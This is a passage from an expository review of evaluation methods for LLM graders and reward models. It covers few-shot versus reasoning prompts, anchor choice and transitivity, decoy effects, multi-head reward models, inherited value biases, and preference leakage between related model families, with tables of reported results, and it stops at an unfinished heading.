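*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* provides the best evidence that graders can learn a standard from graded examples. It compared several additions to the prompts of small Qwen 3 graders. Each graded example consisted of two answers and the correct choice between them. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on the four parts of RewardBench. Compute is relative to the plain prompt, averaged over the four parts.

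| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| 3 examples | 92.0% | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | 3.7× |
| 7 examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

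Seven graded examples in the prompt raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, while reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with less than a quarter of the compute. The gains from examples were large on safety and hard chat but small on reasoning tasks, where the grader has to find an error in the answer itself and a verdict on another problem helps little.

Examples beat reasoning only on safety, where they did so for all three model sizes. Which refusals count as good is largely a matter of policy, which a grader can't work out through more reasoning but can infer from examples or read in a rubric. Rubrics did even better than examples for the two larger models. Copied labels can't easily explain the gain from examples, because the study presented every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first or second answer would have cancelled out. But the study didn't test reversed verdicts or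 unrelated examples, so the examples may mainly have helped the small models understand the task.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped references is a harder test, because GPT-4o tended not to follow the standard it was given. Their graded examples all used a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. Some marked an obviously wrong name correct because the reference contained it, and marked the true winner incorrect for the same reason. On the four datasets with random swaps, these examples reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy by at most 4.4 points and slightly increased it on SciQ. The direct instruction to judge only by the reference helped more, reducing the loss by 9 to 15 points, though more varied examples might have worked better than these did.

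## Does the verdict depend on which other answers are compared?

A benchmark with one anchor ranks models by comparing each with the anchor rather than with each other. This works if the grader's preferences are transitive, meaning that a grader that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When a grader chooses among several answers at once, a related question is whether the odds between A and B stay the same after C is added. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If it holds, and a grader picks A twice as often as B before C is added and takes 40% of the choices, A should get 40% and B 20%.

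A reward model that scores each answer separately meets both conditions on any single prompt, but an LLM grader that sees the answers together may not.

### What two anchors can prove

Suppose a grader's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one strength s per model. A's expected win rate against anchor X is then σ(s_A − s_X), and B's is σ(s_B − s_X). Since σ is increasing, A has the higher expected win rate exactly when s_A − s_X > s_B − s_X. The anchor's strength cancels out, leaving s_A > s_B. Changing the anchor can therefore change the win rates but not the expected order of A and B.

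The win rates below are invented.

| | Against anchor X | Against anchor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 55% | 58% |
| Implied s_A − s_B | +0.20 | −0.32 |

No pair of strengths fits both columns. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 7 percentage points, so the reversal could easily be chance. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the reversal would refute this model of the grader.

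Changing the anchor could reverse the ranking of two models even if the grader is a scalar reward model that gives every answer a fixed score. Suppose model A writes better than model B but is worse at mathematics. If anchor X beats both models on every mathematics prompt, only the writing prompts separate them, and A comes out ahead. If anchor Y beats both on every writing prompt, B comes out ahead. So a reversal wouldn't prove that the grader contradicts itself about any individual answer.

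### Cycles on single prompts

Finding contradictions in the grader itself requires looking at individual prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and answers from 20 models. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers in both orders, then averaged each grader's probabilities for each answer over the two orders.

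A hard violation occurs when the three preferences among A, B and C can't fit into one ranking. Counting these violations ignores how close the verdicts are. If A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C, a 49% chance of A beating C counts as much as a 0% chance. To account for this, the soft measure predicts each pair's win probability from the other two. For example, if A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats B about 73% of the time. The soft measure then calculates the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities for each pair, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, and averages the three gaps.

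GPT-4-Turbo made hard violations on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8% when all three were close in strength. The soft measure was also highest for close models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the hard violation rate was 21–23% regardless of which models were compared, close to the 25% expected from three coin flips. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences depended on the order of the answers.

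Position effects don't explain all the violations, since some of GPT-4-Turbo's occurred on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its preferences. Asking it to reason first reduced its position bias but increased the violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are similar, the grader can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because its criteria shift from pair to pair.

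Newer graders also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences about long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

### Replacing the anchor with a tournament

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the win rates over all instructions, but the rates didn't fit the formula exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

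The researchers ranked the 20 models with each model in turn as the anchor. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position. These figures may overstate the anchor's effect, because sampling noise can make closely matched models swap places, and a single swap changes two positions.

As an alternative, they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results. They measured the improvement with Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in opposite orders:

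τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

With a correction for answer length, the anchor-based ranking had a τ of 0.821 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, and the tournament ranking had a τ of 0.863. Of the 190 possible pairs of the twenty models, the anchor-based ranking ordered 17 differently from the human ranking, and the tournament ordered 13 differently. The length correction had a much larger effect, since the anchor-based ranking ordered 35 pairs differently without it.

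In a full tournament, a developer adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 would need to compare it with all 20. Xu and colleagues' alternative, SWIM, picks only opponents close to the new model's estimated strength, so the number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models. SWIM performed almost as well as the full tournament.

A tournament averages each answer's results over its opponents, but the grader's preferences can still be intransitive. Bradley–Terry strengths give a ranking even when the results are mostly cyclic, so the ranking alone doesn't show how well it fits them. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise results into a part that fits one ranking and parts made up of cycles.

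### Why the strongest model makes a poor anchor

Many developers will keep using an anchor because it requires fewer comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. Five open models judged every pairing of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers could then use each of the models as the anchor and compare the resulting ranking with the one from all pairs.

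With DeepSeek-v3 as the grader, Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.818 with o3 as the anchor to 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B. The two rankings therefore ordered 21 of the 231 pairs of models differently with o3, and 5 with Gemma. (Another table in the paper gives 0.844 and 0.983 for the same grader, with the same gap.) The best anchors tended to come from the middle of the ranking. The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor for all five graders.

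The problem with o3 is that it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Two models that both lose to the anchor may differ greatly in quality, but the verdicts don't show it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ. If a share q of the other models beats the anchor on a prompt, and there are no ties, the share of pairs with different verdicts is about

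2q(1 − q).

Comparing two models with an anchor model is informative only if they get different verdicts against it. If the only verdicts were win and loss, two randomly chosen models would differ 18% of the time when one model in ten beats the anchor, rising to a maximum of 50% when half of them do. The measured rates were higher because the graders also distinguished clear wins from slight ones. Averaged over all prompts and pairs of models, 45% of the comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

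Fewer informative prompts mean that a benchmark needs more prompts in total. Suppose one model does better than another on a share p of the prompts that separate them. To detect this with a one-sided sign test, which only counts how often each model does better, the number of informative prompts must be

n = [(1.645 × ½ + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½)]².

The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 55%, n is 617. Dividing by the informative share gives 617/0.61 ≈ 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor and 617/0.45 ≈ 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750. For p = 60%, n falls to 153, so Arena-Hard is large enough with either anchor.

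These totals assume the same informative share for every pair of models. Models of similar strength probably receive equal verdicts more often, so they may need even more prompts to separate. A test that also uses the size of each win needs somewhat fewer. At the average informative share of 54%, it needed 930 prompts in a simulation, while the sign test needs 1,143.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding external anchors where possible. With three models, comparing all pairs takes no more comparisons than comparing each with an outside anchor. For a full leaderboard, they suggest a mid-ranked anchor and a trial run. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors.

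They also claim that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of grader. Depending on the grader, rankings made with the best and worst of the 22 anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their τ with the human ranking. When the five graders compared all pairs instead, the best and worst graders' rankings differed by 0.18 in τ. But the gap between best and worst usually grows with the number of options, so this comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect for anchors.

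### Lost information or a new standard?

An uninformative anchor makes a ranking noisier without changing how the grader judges, so more prompts should bring the rankings from different anchors together. In the anchor study, the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking rose with the number of prompts and matched that of the all-pairs ranking at about 600 prompts. Agreement for the ranking based on o3 remained much lower, even at 750 prompts.

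This could still be noise, since o3 leaves the fewest informative prompts. It could also arise because an o3-based ranking rests mostly on the third of prompts where some model can beat o3, and these may favour different skills, like the writing and mathematics prompts in the example above. The grader's standard stays the same in both cases.

A developer can test whether the choice of anchor affects the ranking beyond noise by splitting the prompts in half at random. The developer ranks the models separately on each half, first using the same anchor for both halves, then using anchor X for one and anchor Y for the other. If the rankings agree less when the anchors differ, and the two anchors are about equally informative, the choice of anchor probably makes a systematic difference. To find out whether the grader's standard has changed, the developer would then have to look for contradictions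 on single prompts that persist when the comparisons are repeated.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether random variation around one fixed ranking could explain such contradictions. If every item has one score and the noise is independent, then when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Seven open language models broke this rule by more than noise could explain in nearly all tests, even with the prompt wording and answer order held fixed.

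The researchers suggest that a model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. For example, a grader might rank three answers A-B-C by accuracy, B-C-A by clarity and C-A-B by brevity. If it used each ranking equally often, it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times out of three. Mixtures often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. However, the models compared jokes, city populations, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas, not answers to a prompt.

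A single strength score per model doesn't fully explain human verdicts either. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the strength scores implied, relative to pairs of unrelated models. One explanation is that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ, which makes small advantages more decisive. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

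### Decoys

When the grader sees three answers in one prompt, the third can also change the choice between the other two. Marketing researchers found such an effect in people in the early 1980s and called it the attraction effect. They added a decoy to a pair of options, making it worse than one of them in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. Hardly anyone chooses the decoy, but adding it makes the option that beats it in every respect more popular.

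In grading, answer A might be thorough but long, and answer B short but incomplete. A decoy for A would be a slightly longer version of A with an error in it. If adding the decoy made the grader choose A over B more often, its verdict would depend on an answer that nobody should prefer.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested for decoy effects in language models choosing between products with different prices and quality ratings. They report stronger biases after instruction tuning, but their decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product 20 percentage points more often when the decoy was next to it, but chose the expensive product 18 points less often when the decoy was next to that one. Mistral-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, choosing the expensive product 24 points more often and the cheaper one 3 points less often when the decoy was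 next to each. A general shift towards cheap or expensive products whenever a third option appears would explain these results just as well as a decoy effect would.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) gives clearer evidence. In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose a nurse to hire. One candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other had 6 and 3. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5, worse than the first candidate on both counts. Adding the decoy made both models choose the first candidate more often, averaged over all six orders of the candidates. The same happened for five other jobs, except that GPT-4 showed no significant effect for mechanical engineers.

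Decoys that were worse than the second candidate but not the first helped the second candidate, so a general preference for one type of experience can't explain the pattern. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. But the candidates differed in only two qualifications, each given as years of experience or an educational degree. This made it obvious when one candidate was worse than another, which is seldom the case with long answers.

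### Adding an option to a list of labels

The most careful test of added options dates from October 2026. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option in a list. Its task was to choose labels for texts, such as the purpose of a bank customer's message, not to grade answers. (Such models can also serve as judges, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compares eight of them with LLM graders.)

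The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the experiment. They gave Jev the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third. They ran every set of options twice to subtract the changes that happen even when the options stay the same. The table shows how often the top choice changed on the banking messages.

| Added label | Top choice changed |
|---|---|
| None (identical repeat) | 1% |
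| From an unrelated field | 5.6% |
| Random banking label | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 14.7% |

Most additions changed the choice in 5–6% of cases, even though a label from an unrelated field received only about 0.1% of the probability. The 15% figure for paraphrases may overstate the practical effect. In a quarter of cases, Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording, so some of the changes are probably switches from the wrong label to a paraphrase of it.

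On messages where both labels were plausible, Jev gave the correct label an average probability of 66%, which fell only to 64% when a paraphrase of the wrong label was added. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, an exact copy of the wrong label would have drawn as much probability as the original, and the correct label would have fallen to 49%. The paraphrase therefore took its share almost entirely from the label it copied. A label that was only similar to the wrong one also took probability from it. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of an attraction effect, in which the wrong label would have gained probability.

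Seeing the alternatives can make a judgement more accurate as well as less stable. Asking a separate yes/no question about each label made the probabilities almost independent of the list, but the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. LLM graders showed a similar trade-off on RMGAP, the test with four answers in different styles. They did better ranking all four answers together than scoring them one at a time.

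For comparison, Rajput and colleagues read label probabilities from an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model with all the options in its prompt. Adding one option typically shifted the log-odds between the original two by 0.7 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for Jev. A shift of 1 can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. The language model works more like an LLM grader than Jev does, but it was much less accurate and hadn't been tuned to follow instructions.

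### Graders that see three answers

Bakshi and colleagues ran a comparable test on actual LLM graders. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and four graders, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, picked the best of three answers. In one condition, two of the answers came from closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the third came from an outsider. In the other condition, an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related answers. The researchers rotated the order of the answers and measured the odds that a grader picked the outsider's answer rather than the related answer that appeared in both conditions.

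If related answers compete mainly with each other, these odds should be higher when both are present. They were higher for all four graders, with an average rise in log-odds of 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This effect is small. It would turn an even contest between the outsider and the remaining related answer into about 52.5% against 47.5%.

Even this figure pools the choices from all prompts. Related models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so the pooled odds can shift even if every answer has a fixed score. When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift remained clearly positive for two graders, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each. Those two seem to judge an answer differently depending on which other answers it is compared with, while the evidence for the other two graders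 is inconclusive.

The related answers in this experiment came from different versions or sizes of the same model, and none was written to be worse than another in every respect. A similar test with such deliberately inferior answers could reveal an attraction effect in grading, but nobody seems to have run one yet.

Some grading methods assume that the other answers influence a score and try to average out that influence. BatchEval, as *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes it, scores ten answers in one prompt and repeats this for five rounds, mixing answers with different scores in each batch. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) has the grader score answers in groups of three and averages six scores for each answer. It argues that a grader that sees no other answers tends to give the same mark repeatedly. Averaging reduces the influence of any particular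 other answer, but the final score still depends on the pool from which the answers are drawn. Adding many weak answers to that pool may change the scores of the answers already in it.

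## How do shared weights and shared origins affect judgements?

The effect of shared weights or origins on a judgement depends on what is shared. Inside an evaluator, one network may perform several functions, such as scoring answers and predicting text. An evaluator and the model it grades may come from the same base model, the general language model that developers adapt for particular tasks. They may also have separate weights but have training data in common or belong to one family, such as Llama or Qwen. For example, a developer might train a reward model from one Llama model and use it to score answers from another. An LLM grader might also score a model that learned to write by imitating the grader's answers.

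### A reward model that can still write

The linear output layer of an explicit reward model, called the head, usually starts with a random weight vector u. The network below it, called the backbone, produces the representation h. The score is u · h, so training can raise it by moving h in the direction of u. This direction is random at first, so the early changes can damage useful features that the language model had already learned.

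Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed also keeping the language model's original head, which predicts the next word. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) has a reward head and a text head that use the same hidden representations. Training minimises

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and α sets the balance between the two losses. In the most reliable version, L_text falls as the chosen answers become more probable. A change to the representations that improves the scores but ruins word prediction raises L_text, which discourages such changes. This kind of restraint is called regularisation.

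The researchers trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tested the reward models on new comparisons from that collection and on two outside datasets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
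|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Three models combined | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM improved accuracy more on the outside datasets than on familiar data. Trained on 40,000 comparisons, it was more accurate on both outside datasets than the ordinary model trained on ten times as many. The model with a frozen backbone had the lowest accuracy throughout, so changing the representations helps, but within limits.

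It is less clear why GRM works. The text loss may protect old features, but it also gives the model extra practice on good answers. Training a version with the text loss on unrelated writing would help separate the two effects.

GRM did less well in later tests. Yang and colleagues had reported that the score from a "gold" reward model kept rising when they optimised a chat model against GRM with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, and the gold score rose quickly and then fell.

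They also trained GRM on a different dataset, Skywork, and used it for best-of-n sampling on Unified-Feedback prompts. The gold score fell as n grew with the Gemma model, but showed no clear decline with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, so part of the fall may reflect different standards in the two datasets rather than errors in GRM.

### Do separate heads measure separate attributes?

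Some reward models have a head for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each head has its own weights, but all of them use the same representation:

rᵢ = wᵢ · h.

If longer answers in the training data had higher ratings for both helpfulness and correctness, both heads might learn to reward length. Both scores would then partly measure length.

Training one head can also change another head's scores, because both depend on the backbone. A training step on a helpfulness rating changes a new answer's correctness score by an amount proportional to

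∇r_correctness(new) · ∇r_helpfulness(training answer),

where ∇ covers only the parameters of the backbone. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same arrangement for heads that generate text. Each head learns only from its own objective, while the backbone learns from all of them.

Freezing the backbone removes this interaction. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which assesses research questions, keeps its 20-billion-parameter language model fixed and trains only the heads. But two heads on a frozen backbone can still use the same shortcut, since both have access to length information in the representation.

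Zhang and colleagues see the interaction as an advantage. Their model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and others for attributes. Its loss adds the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs to the squared error on attribute ratings. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions,

average attribute score ≥ c · overall score − ε,

where c and ε are constants that can't be negative. One condition is that the attribute ratings and the overall preferences are positively related. They conclude that a high overall score guarantees respectable quality on the attributes.

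The theorem also assumes that the representations are bounded, which keeps all the scores within some range, so a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two scores. The inequality is informative only if ε is small and c is clearly above zero. It applies to the average score, so an answer could score 1 for correctness and 5 each for clarity and politeness and still average 3.7.

For the smaller Gemma-based model with 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the overall head's average on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0%, compared with 69.5% for the best GRM variant. For a Mistral-based model, the accuracy of the average attribute score in identifying the preferred answer rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench. Some of the gain may come from more data, because the joint model learned from both preference pairs and attribute ratings, while each model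 it was compared with had only one of these.

Both benchmarks also compare answers on overall quality, so they can't show whether the correctness head measures correctness. A direct test would be to lengthen a correct answer without changing its content and check whether its correctness score stays the same.

Even a separate head for a known shortcut may not be enough. ODIN, an earlier method, has one head for quality and another for length, but the gold score fell when Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimise a chat model against it on unfamiliar prompts.

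### Tying scores together within an answer

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, add a different constraint to GRM. A reward model can score an unfinished answer, and one can think of that score as an average over possible continuations. If the next word has probability p, then

r(before the word) = p · r(after the word) + (1 − p) · r(other continuations).

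If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a word with probability p can change the score by at most 1 − p. For example, a word with a probability of 95% should change the score by no more than 0.05.

The method labels every unfinished part of a chosen answer good and every unfinished part of a rejected answer bad. How much each part counts in training depends on p, which a separate language model supplies, and on how well the neighbouring part's score already fits the label. Neighbouring scores therefore move together, most strongly where the next word is predictable.

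With 40,000 comparisons and the small Gemma model, the new method raised the average on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. The 73.0% comes from the researchers' own version of GRM. The original paper reported 69.5%, so the two versions of GRM differ by more than the new method adds. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was only 0.5 points, but it was 2.3 points when both methods averaged the scores over the last few words of each answer.

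Performance fell by 0.6 points without the word probabilities and by 2.3 points without the neighbours' scores. The theory is mainly about the probabilities, so it explains only a small part of the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues also tried having the reward model and the language model that supplies p share one backbone, which the language model's text loss was not allowed to change. This saved computation but did not clearly improve accuracy. With 40,000 comparisons, the shared version did 1.1 points worse than two separate networks.

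### What a reward model inherits from its base model

GRM is designed to preserve part of what the base model learned. Ordinary reward models also keep some of it, including biases their developers may not want. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, all built from Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

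The researchers then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a psychological word list. "Agency" words concern a person's own goals, like "success", and "communion" words concern relationships, like "love". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

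The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so a general bias towards certain words can't explain it. Before any reward training, the base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so the team trained its own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical data and settings. When they were trained on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early and levelled off about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and even that many didn't close the gap between either of them and a reward model built from Qwen.

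Preference data seldom include direct comparisons of love and freedom, so they leave largely undetermined which one a reward model ranks higher. The base model's representations presumably determine this instead, much as they seem to affect the constants that the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix.

GRMs built from Llama still differed strikingly from those built from Gemma after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Preserving the original model's representations may therefore preserve its preferences along with useful features. Christian and colleagues call for a more targeted experiment, since these GRMs differed from the team's own reward models in both training data and method.

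One-word answers are also very different from the answers that reward models normally score. A Llama-based reward model that scores agency words highly may not prefer answers written by Llama, and the study didn't test whether it does.

A shared starting model can even be an advantage in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that chat models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse when the reward model was built from a different starting model, even if it had a high benchmark score. When the starting models and prompts matched, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good results. One possible reason is that a reward model is more reliable on answers like those its own starting model would write.

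### Graders and the models that learned from them

Many developers train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and some then use the stronger model to grade the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives the new model an unfair advantage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate "student" copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers in pairs.

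The study compares the same student's win rates under two graders. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the grader and 40% when the other student's teacher is, its average is 50% and its relative advantage is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' relative advantages. For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as grader and 38% with the other's.

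| Teachers compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but all the high scores involve Gemini. Gemini may favour its own students, or GPT-4o and Llama may share preferences that the answers from Gemini's students don't satisfy. A score that averages over both graders can't distinguish between these explanations.

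In further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect was weaker when the grader was more distantly related to the source of the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the grader's family, same series | 8.9% |
| Another model from the grader's family, different series | 2.8% |

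The bias also depended on how the student learned. The score was 5.2% when students learned through DPO from only the large models' preferences between answers, and −2.7% when they only saw four of the large model's answers in their prompts. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from imitating the large model's text.

The graders didn't need to recognise their students. Asked whether an answer came from their own student, they did no better than guessing, although a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

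To find out which features mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was removed, to 9.8% when the formatting was removed, and to 11.2% when the wording was changed. The effect of wording was almost three quarters as large as that of style in this case, though the researchers describe it as minor. Some of each reduction may come from the rewriting itself, since it makes all the answers sound more like the model that rewrote them.

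A grader's preference for models trained on its output is an error only if their answers aren't better. On comparisons that humans had also judged, GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from these models 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Warning GPT-4 in the prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. There was no unrelated grader for comparison, so other graders might overrate the same models too.

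### Four families grading each other

Two models from one family may favour each other's answers even if neither learned directly from the other. This is hard to measure, since a grader may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with answers and graders from four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each grader compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements across the four graders. No grader judged its own answers, so the results concern family preference rather than self-preference.

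An answer received a support of 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both and 0.5 if the verdict reversed, with ties counting half. One could measure bias by comparing the support a grader gives its own family with the support it gives the others. But this mixes bias with quality. In the researchers' model, the average support from grader g for family f is

P(g, f) = ½ + b_f + γ_gf,

where b_f is the general strength of family f's answers and γ_gf is the extra support from this particular grader. Because both kinds of term sum to zero across the four families, the simple comparison equals 4/3 · (b_f + γ_ff). A strong family makes its grader look biased, and a weak one hides bias.

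The corrected measure compares different graders on the same answers. It takes the support that family f gets from its own grader and subtracts the average support it gets from the other three, which removes b_f and leaves 4/3 · γ_ff. The third column and the simple estimates for Llama and Gemma follow from the published figures.

| Family | Support from own grader | Own grader's support for other families | Other graders' support for this family | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate |
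|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi unbiased by the simple estimate, but their corrected estimates are the same. The simple estimates correlated at 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers. After the correction, all four families show a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points from their own grader. The overall average is 6.7 points either way, because this confound only changes how the effect is divided among the families.

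The correction accounts for a family's average quality, but a grader might still detect real merits in particular answers that the other graders miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts on 248 comparisons to their statistical model, and the estimated family effect hardly changed. This is evidence against that explanation, but the two human annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so their verdicts may have missed small differences in quality.

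The effect also depends on which graders are on the panel. Without the Qwen grader, the average lift fell to 3.7 points. Like the leakage score, the lift is measured relative to the other graders, so it could mean that a family's own grader scores too high or that the others score too low.

Swapping the two answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. A grader with a stable preference and independent random errors would reverse at most half of its choices, so the order of the answers must have affected Gemma's. A grader that ignored content and chose the first answer about 88% of the time would have the same reversal rate as Gemma.

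Averaging over both orders stops this habit from looking like family preference, but it also hides any real preference in pairs where the verdict changes with the order. Among pairs with a consistent verdict, the average lift was 21.1 points. Selecting only those pairs changes which prompts and graders count, so this figure isn't a better estimate.

Changing the composition of a panel with one grader from each family altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. A panel with only the Gemma grader disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because of the Gemma grader's position bias. Including more families can balance out such biases, but graders from different families still share many errors.

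### Does familiarity explain the lift?

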